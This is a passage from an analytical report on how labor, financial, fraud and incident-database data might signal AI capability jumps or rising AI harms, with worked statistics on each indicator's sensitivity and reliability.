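These figures hold only if claims are otherwise stable. A mild recession could easily raise claims by more than 5%, and Equitable Growth notes that natural disasters and other disruptions affect them too. Dividing high-exposure claims by low-exposure claims would cancel out shared changes, as New York's fever ratio does. If each varies independently by 5%, the ratio varies by about 7%, and the smallest rise the chart can detect in six months increases from about 5% to 7%. That loss of sensitivity is reasonable, but the ratio still doesn't isolate AI, because interest rates and other economic changes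 can affect office workers and truck drivers differently.

### Stanford's payroll data and Yale's null results

Payroll records also cover people who keep their jobs. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses records from the payroll company ADP to track employment by age and AI exposure. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now updates the main results every month in its Canaries Dashboard. At launch, the dashboard covered 25,000 firms that had used ADP for at least five years. In November 2022, those firms employed 4.6 million workers whose occupations the lab could identify.

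The August 2026 revision of *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found no widespread job losses but a growing gap among workers aged 22 to 25. Their employment in highly exposed occupations was 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with less exposed ones. Employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others, and 0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81. The 19% is therefore a relative gap, not the share of these workers who lost their jobs.

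Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Some of the difference in trends predates the widespread use of generative AI, and the gap shrinks when they account for education. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. But it remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and it has kept widening since interest rates peaked.

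The Budget Lab at Yale, which studies the whole workforce, has consistently found no clear effect of AI. Its researchers wrote for Brookings that the mix of occupations had been broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. According to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026), the lab's 14 October 2026 analysis again found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment.

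The Stanford and Yale results are compatible. In the Stanford sample, workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of jobs in November 2022. If between half and two thirds of them were in exposed occupations, a 19% shortfall among them amounts to 0.7% to 0.9% of all jobs. Some of the missing workers will have found work elsewhere. An effect this small could easily go undetected in national totals.

Unemployment surveys are not very sensitive either. Anthropic estimates that the main US household survey could detect a difference only if the unemployment rate of highly exposed workers rose by about one percentage point more than that of unexposed workers. Highly exposed workers' normal rate is about 3%, so this would be an increase of a third. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, finds that unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 points for the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points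 for the least exposed. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in June to August 2026 compared with previous summers or with other groups. These results make a large effect unlikely, but they do not rule out one the size of Stanford's.

### Why slower hiring escapes claims data

Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 150 leave each year for other jobs or retirement. If it stops replacing them because AI can do part of the work, it has 850 employees a year later without laying anyone off. Neither the 150 who left nor the 150 who would have replaced them file unemployment claims.

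People who have never had a job usually can't claim unemployment benefits, because eligibility depends on past earnings. Household surveys have no previous occupation listed for them, so researchers can't assign them an exposure score. Some go back to college or stop looking for work, and then they don't count as unemployed.

This is a serious weakness in the tracker, because most of the evidence for an AI effect concerns hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the 19% gap mainly to reduced hiring. Anthropic found that young workers started jobs in exposed occupations at a 14% lower rate after ChatGPT's release than in 2022, a difference that was only just statistically significant. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) also reports that AI's effects may be appearing as slower hiring rather than higher unemployment.

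A hiring slowdown could reduce unemployment claims. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, found that rates of finding and switching jobs have fallen more for workers highly exposed to AI than for other groups. An employer that can shrink by not replacing people who retire or leave needs fewer layoffs, so claims would stay low while the job market for new graduates got worse.

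### The Sahm rule in 2024

Economists already have an early warning rule with a fixed threshold for recessions. Claudia Sahm, then an economist at the Federal Reserve, proposed it in 2019. It gives a signal when

average unemployment rate of the last 3 months − lowest such average in the previous 12 months ≥ 0.5 points

In revised data, the Sahm rule had signaled every US recession since 1970 within a few months of its start, with no false alarms. On 2 August 2024, the government published an unemployment rate of 4.3% for July, after 4.1% in June and 4.0% in May. The three-month average was 4.13%, which was 0.53 points above its low of 3.6% a year earlier. This triggered the rule, but no recession followed.

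Sahm warned at the time that the signal might be misleading. In earlier recessions, unemployment had risen mainly because employers cut jobs, while in 2024 part of the rise came from immigrants and others who had started looking for work.

The earlier record was also weaker evidence than it seemed. If a rule has had no false alarms in 49 years, the 95% upper limit on its true rate of false alarms is about 3/49 a year, or one every 16 years. A single failure after five decades is therefore unsurprising. The 0.5 threshold also came from studying past recessions, so those recessions were not an independent test of it.

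Although the Sahm rule failed, it has an advantage over California's tracker. Its threshold was public before the data arrived, so everyone could see the failure. The tracker could adopt a similar rule for high-exposure claims. But there have been no AI-driven waves of unemployment from which to set the threshold, and the published average moved by about 6% between July and October 2026 alone, partly because of changes in seasonal adjustment.

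### Can labor data date a capability jump?

If employers take six months to adopt a much better model and reorganize their work, then give the usual 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, unemployment claims start to rise about eight months after the model's release. Publishing the data and detecting the rise with a CUSUM add another three and a half to six and a half months, so the alarm comes roughly a year after release, long after direct tests have shown the jump in capability. Using layoff notices instead would save up to two months, but they cover only large layoffs.

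The delay matters less for detecting a lasting increase in the rate of progress, because direct tests are also slow to show one. But AI progress sped up during 2024, and the payroll data show no sign of it. Stanford's gap reached 15% in the 32 months from November 2022 to July 2025, an average of 0.47 points a month, and then grew by four points in the next 11 months, or 0.36 a month.

Labor data can also make a change seem to start earlier than it did. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) used monthly unemployment claims from all US states up to October 2025. The risk of unemployment in AI-exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and leveled off after the release. University graduates had also started to enter exposed jobs at lower rates before the release.

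The timing matches the rise in interest rates that began in March 2022. When Frank and colleagues leave interest rates out of their model, they find a large effect of AI exposure after ChatGPT's release. That effect is no longer significant once they allow interest rates to affect exposed occupations differently. However, they find that the risk for computer and mathematical occupations rose after the release in a few states, including California, so timing alone cannot rule out AI there.

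Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond to the interest-rate explanation by noting that the gap they found remains after they control for interest-rate effects. They add that exposed young workers had already returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the later decline was more than a correction. This is a fair argument for some AI effect on hiring in recent years, but it doesn't establish when that effect began. With their broadest set of controls, the declines become statistically significant only in 2024, the year of the clearest capability jump. But a gap that widens slowly becomes significant long after it starts, and a larger sample would have shown significance earlier.

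Employers can also act on expectations. A company might stop hiring because it expects AI to do the work soon, or keep its staff for years after AI could do the work. The delay between a change in capability and a change in hiring therefore isn't fixed, so an analyst who knew the exact month hiring slowed still couldn't work out the month of the jump.

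## Financial and economy-wide data

Financial prices have been poor evidence of AI capability, although they can respond quickly. Investors can trade on news of a better model within minutes, whereas an employer may take months to change its hiring. Prices also reflect investors' expectations, so they could move before a model affects the economy. Long-term interest rates have fallen slightly around AI model releases, but too little to detect without already knowing the release dates, and economists disagree about whether good AI news should raise or lower them. Fraud records and national accounts describe actual events, but they arrive late and rarely show whether AI caused them.

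### Why expected transformative AI might raise interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that investors who expect AI to transform the world would push up real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. They consider two extreme outcomes, growth in world output above 30% a year and human extinction. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. People who expect to be dead have no reason to save for later either. In both cases lenders become scarcer, so borrowers have to offer more. The simplest version of the argument is the Ramsey rule,

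r = ρ + g/σ

where *r* is the real interest rate, *g* the growth rate of consumption, *ρ* people's impatience (including any risk of extinction) and *σ* their willingness to move consumption from one year to another. With *ρ* = 1% and *σ* = 1, growth of 1% gives an interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

The effect is much smaller if investors only consider such growth possible. Suppose they see a 10% chance of a decade of 30% growth and otherwise expect 1%. With the same *ρ* and *σ*, the ten-year rate rises from 2.0% to only 3.0%. In the boom, people end up almost 14 times richer and hardly value the bond's payout, so the bond loses about a tenth of its value, which adds about one percentage point to the annual rate over ten years. A 10% chance of extinction within the decade has nearly the same effect, so an analyst could not tell from the rate whether investors had a boom or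 extinction in mind. The rate also moves a lot for other reasons. Between early 2022 and October 2023, while the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation, the yield on ten-year inflation-protected US bonds rose by more than three percentage points.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first applied the argument to the level of interest rates rather than to sudden changes. Real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low in 2023, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong. Their later paper found that higher expected growth went with higher real rates in survey data from up to 89 countries. But those surveys cover ordinary differences in growth, and 30% growth is far outside their range.

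The theory has several exceptions, some of which Chow and colleagues discuss. If AI creates new goods that people badly want, extra money stays valuable and they keep saving. People also keep saving if they care only about their consumption relative to their neighbors', because a boom that lifts everyone equally leaves relative consumption unchanged. Uncertainty also encourages saving and lowers the rate by Var/(2*σ*²), where Var is the variance of growth. This term is usually tiny. At *σ* = 1, the standard deviation of growth would have to reach about 14 points to cancel one extra point of expected growth.

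Two newer arguments suggest that faster growth from AI could lower interest rates. Caleb Maresca's model, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), allows for differences between households. In the model, growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the risk-free rate falls to near zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that this could happen because AI shifts wealth to people who own risky assets, while those whose saving determines the price of safe bonds expect to consume less. Kung and Paron's *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* focuses on the public finances. When growth slows, US government spending falls by only about eight cents for every dollar of lost revenue, so faster growth greatly improves the budget and makes government bonds safer. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would raise the value of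 US government debt by $1.3 trillion, which would lower yields.

An analyst therefore doesn't know whether to watch for a rise or a fall. Share prices are no easier to interpret, because faster growth raises future profits but also the interest rate at which investors discount them, and a risk of extinction lowers prices.

### Bond yields around model releases

An event study compares prices shortly before and after known dates. In *Pricing Transformative AI*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) applied this method to major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term US government bond yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average from 15 trading days before a release to 15 trading days after it. To judge whether this was chance, they repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates. The downward direction was unusual, but the size of the moves, ignoring direction, was not, so someone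 watching yields without knowing the release dates would have seen nothing unusual.

In recent years, yields have typically changed by about 0.06 percentage points a day, which implies a typical drift of about 0.33 points over 30 trading days. A fall of 0.1 points is less than a third of that drift. It begins to stand out only after averaging over 30 releases, which reduces the scatter to about 0.06 points.

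The July 2026 version of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* covers 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025 and again finds that bond yields fall by about 0.1 points. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, the p-value is 0.039 for the 15-day window and 0.132 for a 30-day window. A second test, which keeps the release dates fixed and shifts the whole series of yields in time, gives p-values of 0.080 and 0.150. These results are moderate evidence that the pattern is real. Yields start to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outside testers already have the model. This would be an early sign if it were visible for a single release.

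Andrews and Farboodi also looked at Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. The median forecast date for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around 17 of the releases, and yields fell significantly only around those 17. In a simple model, the average release would mean that investors expect consumption to grow 0.049 points a year more slowly, or that they see a lower chance of an extreme outcome. Either effect would be a strange response to good news about AI progress, which is one reason to take the explanations of Maresca and of Kung and Paron seriously.

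*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025), which added models with freely downloadable weights, provides the strongest evidence against reading these moves as a response to capability. Across 47 releases, yields fell by about 0.1 points around the 24 closed models and rose by about as much around the 23 open ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. If yields were responding to capability, they should move more for better models, but Björkegren found no clear link to a model's performance or its distance from the frontier. Yields in this sample also did not depend on how the Metaculus forecast moved, contrary to the later result of Andrews and Farboodi. Björkegren notes that the original estimates imply an improbably large total effect, a 1.5-point fall in long-term yields from the releases of 2023 and 2024.

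Share prices reacted even less. In the July 2026 study, the S&P 500 index and shares of the chipmaker Nvidia mostly moved no differently around releases than around random dates.

### The software sell-off of February 2026

Individual industries can react much more strongly. In early February 2026, Anthropic released plug-ins that adapt Claude Cowork, its tool for office work, to fields such as law, sales and data analysis. Reuters' *$1 Trillion Erased from Software Stocks on AI Fears* (2026) reports that the S&P 500 software and services index fell by nearly 4% on Tuesday 3 February and by another 0.73% the next day. The index lost about $830 billion in market value over six consecutive losing sessions. Shares in Thomson Reuters, which sells legal information, fell 18% on the Tuesday, according to ITPro's *Why Anthropic sent software stocks into freefall*. Semafor's *Software stock rout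 deepens as new Claude tool targets financial work* (2026) reports that financial service shares fell two days later, when Anthropic launched a version for financial work.

A detector on software shares would have raised an alarm that week, but the event was a launch of plug-ins, not a new model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude triggered a trillion-dollar selloff*, notes that the company's next model, Claude Opus 4.6, came out days later. The plug-ins may have raised deployed capability a little by making existing abilities easier to use, but Epoch AI's capabilities index shows no break at that time. The slide had also started before the launch. Cyber Daily's *Anthropic's latest products cause stock market slump as traditional SaaS offerings questioned* (2026) counts the losses from 28 January, and Nolan places the launch in the following week.

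The index dropped sharply again between 20 and 24 February. According to *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI*, software shares then recovered somewhat as Anthropic announced partnerships with some of the same companies. The partnerships changed investors' view of who would profit from Claude, which is what share prices measure, without making Claude any less capable.

Another problem is that prices respond only to surprises. If investors already expect a large jump, prices may not move when it arrives on schedule, while an ordinary release can cause a panic among investors who had not been paying attention.

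Companies' own spending is less likely to reflect a passing mood. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) starts from the $380 billion that the five largest US technology firms invested in 2025 and the forecast that they would spend roughly double that in 2026. These firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match, so the spending is evidence that they expect such growth. However, they are betting on future AI and announce their plans quarterly and years ahead, so the figures reveal little about what models can do this month.

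### Tests for structural breaks and explosive prices

Economists have their own versions of the charts used in quality control. Chu, Stinchcombe and White published one for regression models in 1996, in *Monitoring Structural Change*. The analyst fits an equation to *m* past periods, for example one that predicts software shares from the whole stock market. Each new period then yields a prediction error *w*, in standard deviations, and the analyst updates the equation before predicting the next one. One form of the test raises an alarm after *n* new periods if

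|w₁ + … + w_n| > √{(m + n) · [a² + ln(1 + n/m)]}

The boundary on the right widens over time, which limits the chance of ever crossing it by accident to about exp(−*a*²/2). With *a*² = 6, that chance is 5% however long the monitoring lasts, whereas a CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm.

That guarantee makes the test slow. With 36 months of history and a lasting shift of one standard deviation in the first new month, the sum crosses the boundary after about 28 months, ignoring noise. A CUSUM with *h* = 5 takes about ten. Updating the equation also makes the shift harder to detect, because the equation gradually adapts to the new level.

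An alarm means the old equation no longer predicts well. The cause could be a change in how strongly software shares respond to interest rates, or a merger of two large firms in the index. The test can narrow down the date of a break, but the analyst has to identify the cause from other evidence.

Phillips, Shi and Yu's *Testing for Multiple Bubbles* (2015) looks for a different pattern. In a speculative bubble, buyers pay more than an asset is worth because they expect to sell it for even more, so the excess has to keep growing in proportion to its size. The test fits

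Δp_t = α + β · p_{t−1} + ε_t

where *p* is usually the ratio of share prices to dividends, and extra terms allow for recent changes. If *β* is zero, *p* is a random walk, which is roughly how prices normally behave. If *β* is positive, *p* grows faster the higher it already is. For early warning, the analyst fits the equation to many periods of different lengths that all end today, takes the largest *t*-statistic for *β*, and compares it with the values that simulated random walks produce.

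This test would probably miss a capability jump that investors recognize immediately, because the price would jump once and then behave normally. A Shewhart chart on daily returns would detect that kind of jump better. Months of growing enthusiasm for AI shares could trigger the test without any new capability. A real acceleration in expected profits that dividends do not yet reflect could also trigger it, so even an alarm with a sound economic basis would not identify its cause.

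### Scoring indicators with the Kaminsky–Reinhart system

Research on financial crises offers a way to compare indicators with one another. In the late 1990s Graciela Kaminsky and Carmen Reinhart studied 76 currency crises and 26 banking crises in 20 countries between 1970 and 1995. An indicator such as exports or share prices gives a signal when it crosses a threshold. For currency crises, a signal is correct if a crisis follows within 24 months. The score is

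noise-to-signal ratio = (share of quiet months with a signal) / (share of pre-crisis months with a signal)

A useless indicator scores 1, because it signals equally often whether or not a crisis is coming. One of the best, an overvalued currency, scored about 0.2.

In a hypothetical record of 300 months, 60 fall within the two years before a crisis. An indicator that signals in 24 of those 60 months and in 24 of the 240 quiet ones scores 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. Half of its signals are false because quiet months are four times as common. A stricter threshold might leave signals in only 6 pre-crisis months and 4 quiet ones. The score would improve to 0.17, but the indicator would miss 90% of the pre-crisis months. Choosing the threshold with the lowest ratio, as the original system did, can therefore produce an indicator that rarely signals before a crisis.

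The system's later record was mixed. Andrew Berg and Catherine Pattillo tested how well three models published before 1997 would have predicted that year's Asian crisis. Two gave no useful forecasts, and the one built on this method was somewhat informative but unreliable. After 2008, Andrew Rose and Mark Spiegel found hardly any variable that explained which countries the global crisis hit hardest. Jeffrey Frankel and George Saravelos disagreed. They found that large currency reserves protected countries and that an overvalued currency was a warning sign, much as in the earlier crises.

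AI has had too few events to calculate a meaningful score. General and specialized capability indexes show two or three steps since March 2023 that each equal at least six months' progress. An indicator that preceded one of three steps would score twice as badly as one that preceded two, and a single lucky month could account for the difference.

### Fraud complaints, bank reports and deepfake losses

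Fraud records measure harm directly, which makes them more suitable for detecting misuse than capability. In the two main US collections of complaints, an analyst who counted only complaints would have missed a steep rise in reported losses in 2024. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 859,532 complaints that year, slightly fewer than the 880,418 of the year before, but reported losses rose by a third, from $12.5 billion to $16.6 billion. The Federal Trade Commission received about 2.6 million fraud reports in both years, but the share of people who said they had lost money rose from 27% to 38%.

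A rise in these totals isn't specific to AI, since higher cryptocurrency prices or a few very large thefts can also increase losses. Both agencies published their 2024 totals in the spring of 2025, so a wave of fraud that began in January 2024 would have been more than a year old by then. Many victims never file a complaint, and those who do often can't tell whether a persuasive message or a familiar voice was generated by AI. Complaint-based counts of AI-assisted fraud therefore also depend on public awareness, and they can rise after a famous deepfake case because more people know to suspect AI.

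Banks have better information, and in the US they must generally report suspicious activity within 30 days of detecting it, or 60 if they have not identified a suspect. In November 2024 the Treasury's financial crimes agency, FinCEN, asked them to mark reports of suspected deepfake fraud with a special key term. A count of reports with that term would be closer to a measure of AI misuse than any complaint total. But it has no baseline from before the request, and it would rise as more bank employees learned to use the term, even if fraud stayed level. The individual reports are also confidential, so only the authorities could run a detailed scan by region or type of fraud.

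Private companies publish totals for deepfake losses, compiled mostly from news reports. Resemble AI, which sells deepfake detection tools, put losses for the first quarter of 2025 at more than $200 million. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup paid criminals about $25 million after a video call with deepfaked colleagues. A single theft of that size would make up about an eighth of the quarterly total, so a CUSUM would work better on the number of cases, which would be steadier. A bank could also record the share of attempted voice or video impersonations that succeed. That share would distinguish better deception from more frequent attempts, although it would also fall whenever the bank improved its checks.

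### Stanford's Transformation Tracker

If AI were transforming the whole economy, national statistics should eventually show it. To track this, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which also runs the payroll dashboard for AI-exposed jobs, launched the Takeoff Tracker on 10 June 2026 (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). Now called the Transformation Tracker, it has 12 indicators, including output and productivity growth, the real interest rate, electricity generation, and the capital share (the share of national income that goes to owners of capital rather than workers).

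Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) explains how the lab grades them. For each indicator, the lab fits a straight line to data up to 2019, usually from 1997, and allows for autocorrelation around the line. It then simulates thousands of possible later paths that fluctuate around the line's 2010 value. Finally it compares the indicator's latest one-year average with the simulated averages:

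| Position among the simulations | Grade |
|---|---|
| 95th percentile or higher | Strong evidence |
| 80th to below 95th | Mild evidence |
| Above 20th to below 80th | Neutral |
| 20th or lower | Contradictory |

In May 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reported no evidence of a transformation in seven indicators, mild evidence in three and strong evidence in two. In the 1 July update, the real interest rate moved from no evidence to mild evidence, which changed the counts to six, four and two. The lab saw no decisive evidence of a transformation in either reading.

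The two series graded "strong", the capital share and the share of software and research in private fixed assets, had both been rising for many years. Because the grades use 2010 as the reference point, a steady rise can be enough for a strong grade. An indicator that rises by 0.2 standard deviations every year is 3.2 standard deviations above its 2010 level by 2026. It is graded "strong" even though its trend never changed and AI may have had nothing to do with it. It would show no excess if it were compared with a continuation of its own trend.

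The lab chose this reference point so that persistent trends would count as evidence and a falling indicator would not count merely for falling more slowly. This is reasonable for judging whether the economy resembles one in the middle of a takeoff, but it works poorly for detecting when something changed.

The launch version of *Tracking the economic singularity* warned that the indicators are consistent with a takeoff but do not prove that one is coming. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely the data would be with a takeoff than without one. Suppose the probability that the capital share keeps rising is 99% in a takeoff and 90% otherwise. Seeing it rise then multiplies the odds of a takeoff by only 1.1, which raises a probability of 5% to about 5.5%. Productivity growth far above anything since 1997 would be much stronger evidence, because it would be very unlikely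 without some major change, but the productivity indicator is still neutral.

The number of positive grades is also hard to interpret. If all 12 indicators only fluctuated around their 2010 levels, on average 0.6 of them would be graded strong, 1.8 mild and 2.4 contradictory. The July reading has more positive grades than this average and no contradictory ones, but long-running trends can produce this pattern without AI. Several indicators also overlap. For example, two of them measure the place of software or research in the capital stock.

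It is also unclear whether interest rates should rise or fall as AI advances. The tracker follows Chow and colleagues in treating a higher real rate as evidence of transformation, but in the study by Andrews and Farboodi, yields fell when forecasters saw faster AI progress. If that pattern is real, good news about AI could push the indicator toward "contradictory".

Output growth has a clearer meaning, but changes in it take a very long time to detect. If annualized quarterly growth has a standard deviation of two percentage points, a lasting rise of one point is a shift of half a standard deviation. Even a sensitive CUSUM with *h* = 3 would need about 17 quarters, or more than four years, to detect it.

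## AI incident reports and providers' usage records

Fraud complaints and economic statistics rarely show whether AI was involved. AI incident databases do, because they record only events that somebody has linked to AI. But they are compiled mostly from news stories, so their counts also depend on what journalists cover and what editors look for. The companies that run AI models have better records, which show what people ask the models to do, but publish only a small part of them.

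### How news stories become counts

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports, usually news articles, that anyone can submit. Its editors group all reports of the same event under one incident number. Under the database's definitions, whether an event qualifies depends mostly on whether someone alleges that it does. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions and found that 123 named contributors had made 84% of them. The number of submissions therefore depends heavily on what a small group of people happen to read.

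The other large collection belongs to the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, and is largely automated. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then classify each AI-related event as an incident if it caused harm, a hazard if it could have, or neither. The monitor adds new articles to an event for four days. Later articles are likely to become a separate event, so a death, the lawsuit months afterwards and the verdict could count as three events.

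Among the OECD monitor's entries for 2025, Mengesha and colleagues found 77 about chatbots encouraging suicide or self-harm in the US. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, three individual cases remained.

The OECD listed about 18,935 entries around 10 November 2026 and about 19,565 around 2 December, an increase of about 29 a day. That is enough for a daily control chart, but the classification method changed in November 2024, and replacing the language models could shift the count again. The OECD also reports that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Like New York's fever ratio, this share partly corrects for growing attention, but a wave of product announcements would also lower it.

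The smaller database shows how easily editorial work can be mistaken for a surge in incidents. *AI Incident Roundup* lists 101 new incident numbers for August to October 2025 (Atherton, 2025) and 108 for the following three months (Atherton, 2026). The numbering implies another 109 from February to April 2026. The count then rose to 148 from May to July, about four standard deviations above the earlier average if incidents arrive independently, which would have triggered an alarm on a Shewhart chart.

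Atherton explains that part of this batch came from a search for older cases in Kosovo and from a backlog. At least 15 of the new entries concern Kosovo, and without them the excess falls to 2.6 standard deviations, below the usual limit. Only about a third of the first 122 entries describe events from those three months. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that the counts for past years also keep changing, so replaying a detector would require copies of the database saved at the time.

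### How a count can double without more harm per use

As explained earlier, the number of recorded incidents is roughly the amount of use, times the harm per use, times the share of harms recorded. An invented example shows what follows from this:

| | Conversations | Harms per million | Harms | Share recorded | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 million | 20 | 2,000 | 2% | 40 |
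| Second year, equally safe systems | 160 million | 20 | 3,200 | 2.5% | 80 |
| Second year, safer systems | 320 million | 10 | 3,200 | 2.5% | 80 |

The count doubles in both versions of the second year, although harm per conversation stays the same in one and halves in the other.

Small improvements at each stage of reporting can greatly increase the share of AI harms that are recorded. Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps between a harm and a database entry. Someone has to notice the harm, recognize that AI caused it, record it and pass the record on. The database then has to pick up the report, and the harm has to fit the database's definition. If 60% of cases pass each step, about 5% reach the database. If 67% pass each step, about 9% do, which nearly doubles the count.

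Self-driving cars are a real example. US regulators received 537 crash reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the cars drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so reported crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to about 5.5 even though the number of reports almost doubled.

### Six phases of an AI harm

Abraham and colleagues tried to find out how much a disease-surveillance approach can recover from such counts. They assign each type of harm to one of six phases, much as health agencies describe the stage of an epidemic:

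| Phase | Meaning |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident |
| Rare occurrence | Occasional incidents, no sustained growth |
| Rapid expansion | Incidents grow faster than use |
| Endemic and unmitigated | A steady, high rate |
| Endemic and mitigated | A steady but lower rate, with less severe harm |
| Rare and mitigated | Few incidents, with working safeguards |

A program assigns each month a phase based on the level of the series and its slope over three months. The researchers tested it on self-driving cars because California requires companies testing them there to report collisions within ten days, which provides an independent check.

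The phases from the incident database matched those from California's reports in 15.3% of 85 months. Some matches happen by luck, and given how often each phase occurred in the two series, luck alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa measures the agreement beyond that:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, so the database was almost no help in identifying the phase in California's data.

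The score is low partly because the database contains so few incidents. It had none in 46 of the 85 months, while California recorded at least one collision every month, so those 46 months could not match. Even perfect agreement in the other 39 would have given a kappa of only about 0.4. The labels are also fragile, since a small change in one threshold moves 26 months, a fifth of the whole series, between "mitigated" and "unmitigated".

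The two sources can move in opposite directions. When the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023, its collisions in California's records fell to almost none, from six to eight a month. Incidents in the database rose slightly, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to the news coverage.

Reading the incident reports worked better than analyzing them statistically. Abraham and colleagues identified three turning points by reading them: the first Waymo incident in February 2016, Cruise's arrival by June 2022 and its exit in October 2023. The last two came six and two months after the nearest breaks an algorithm found in California's data. This is only weak evidence for expert judgment, because the readers already knew the industry's history and no independent panel repeated the reading. The turning points also reflect changes in the number of cars on the road rather than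 in their safety.

### One break in the deepfake data

No official count of deepfakes exists, so Abraham and colleagues could only check whether the signal was stable. They compared monthly counts of 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025 with a model's predictions, which were based on the available software, Google searches for "deepfake" and a smooth time trend. An algorithm then divided the monthly differences into periods with different averages, applying a penalty for each additional period.

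The main analysis found one important transition, in March 2022. The signal averaged 0.43 standard deviations above its long-run mean for the next 43 months and never returned to the earlier pattern. The raw counts did not surge until 2023, so the adjustment seems to reveal the change about a year sooner. But the adjustment used data up to 2025, so an analyst in March 2022 could not have produced the same result.

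The finding that deepfake incidents moved to a higher level is fairly solid, but the exact month also depends on the settings. In a separate check, the main analysis's assumption about how fast old software falls out of use puts the break in September 2021, and assuming a faster rate moves it to February 2022. With a lower penalty, the signal first rises above its long-run average in January 2023 and is almost back to that average by 2025, when the raw count was at its highest.

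Even the phase is debatable. Under the six-phase rules, the years since 2022 count as "endemic and mitigated", but Abraham and colleagues chose "unmitigated" because they found no evidence that any outside measure had reduced the risk. They conclude that their framework can structure expert judgment but not replace it.

### Estimating use and grading confidence

The companion framework by Mengesha and colleagues tries to separate harm from use before anyone interprets a trend. The analyst starts with a precise question, such as how many conversations in which US users seek help with suicidal thoughts lead a chatbot to encourage those thoughts, or fail to discourage them, in a calendar year. The analyst then estimates the harm *H* and the exposure *E*, the number of opportunities for harm, in two periods. The change in harm per opportunity is

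Δ = ln(H₂/H₁) − ln(E₂/E₁)

The problem is "escalating" if exposure and harm per opportunity both rise, and "mitigating" if only exposure rises. If exposure falls, the problem is "concentrating" when harm per opportunity rises and "receding" when it doesn't.

Each estimate gets a confidence tier. Direct measurement, such as mandatory crash reports, ranks highest, followed by combinations of indirect sources and then expert opinion. If even experts can't narrow the answer to within a factor of 100, the analyst abstains. The weaker of the two estimates determines the confidence in the result.

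For the question about suicidal thoughts, Mengesha and colleagues estimate that exposure grew from 4 million conversations in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Harmful responses grew from 2.4 million to 4 million, so the share of conversations with a harmful response fell from 60% to 33%. They assign a 59% probability to the problem being "mitigating", 10% to "escalating", and most of the rest to "unclassifiable".

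That caution is justified. They assume that each harm estimate could be off by a factor of 2 and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. If the errors are independent, harm per conversation would have to roughly triple before the 95% interval showed a change. Errors that affect both years equally cancel out, so the comparison may be able to detect smaller changes. Comparing whole calendar years is still too slow for early warning, and it hides any rise that reverses within the year.

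Deliberate misuse is harder still, because attackers don't report their failed attempts. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms or deepfake investment scams.

The chatbot estimates also depend on two facts that OpenAI published about its own users and models. One, from October 2025, is that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues apply this figure to both years and to all companies, so the threefold rise in exposure they estimate reflects only growth in the number of users.

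### What developers can see

An AI company records use of its models as it happens, so it doesn't have to wait for an employer to cut jobs, a victim to complain or a journalist to write a story. It also knows its total number of requests, so it can calculate rates instead of relying on counts.

The amount of data makes small changes visible. Suppose a company checks a million conversations a day and flags 0.15% of them, or 1,500. The standard deviation from chance alone is about 39, so a 10% rise would be nearly four standard deviations above normal on the first day. Real counts would vary more because of weekdays, news events and new groups of users, but small changes would still be far easier to detect than in a database with one or two entries a day.

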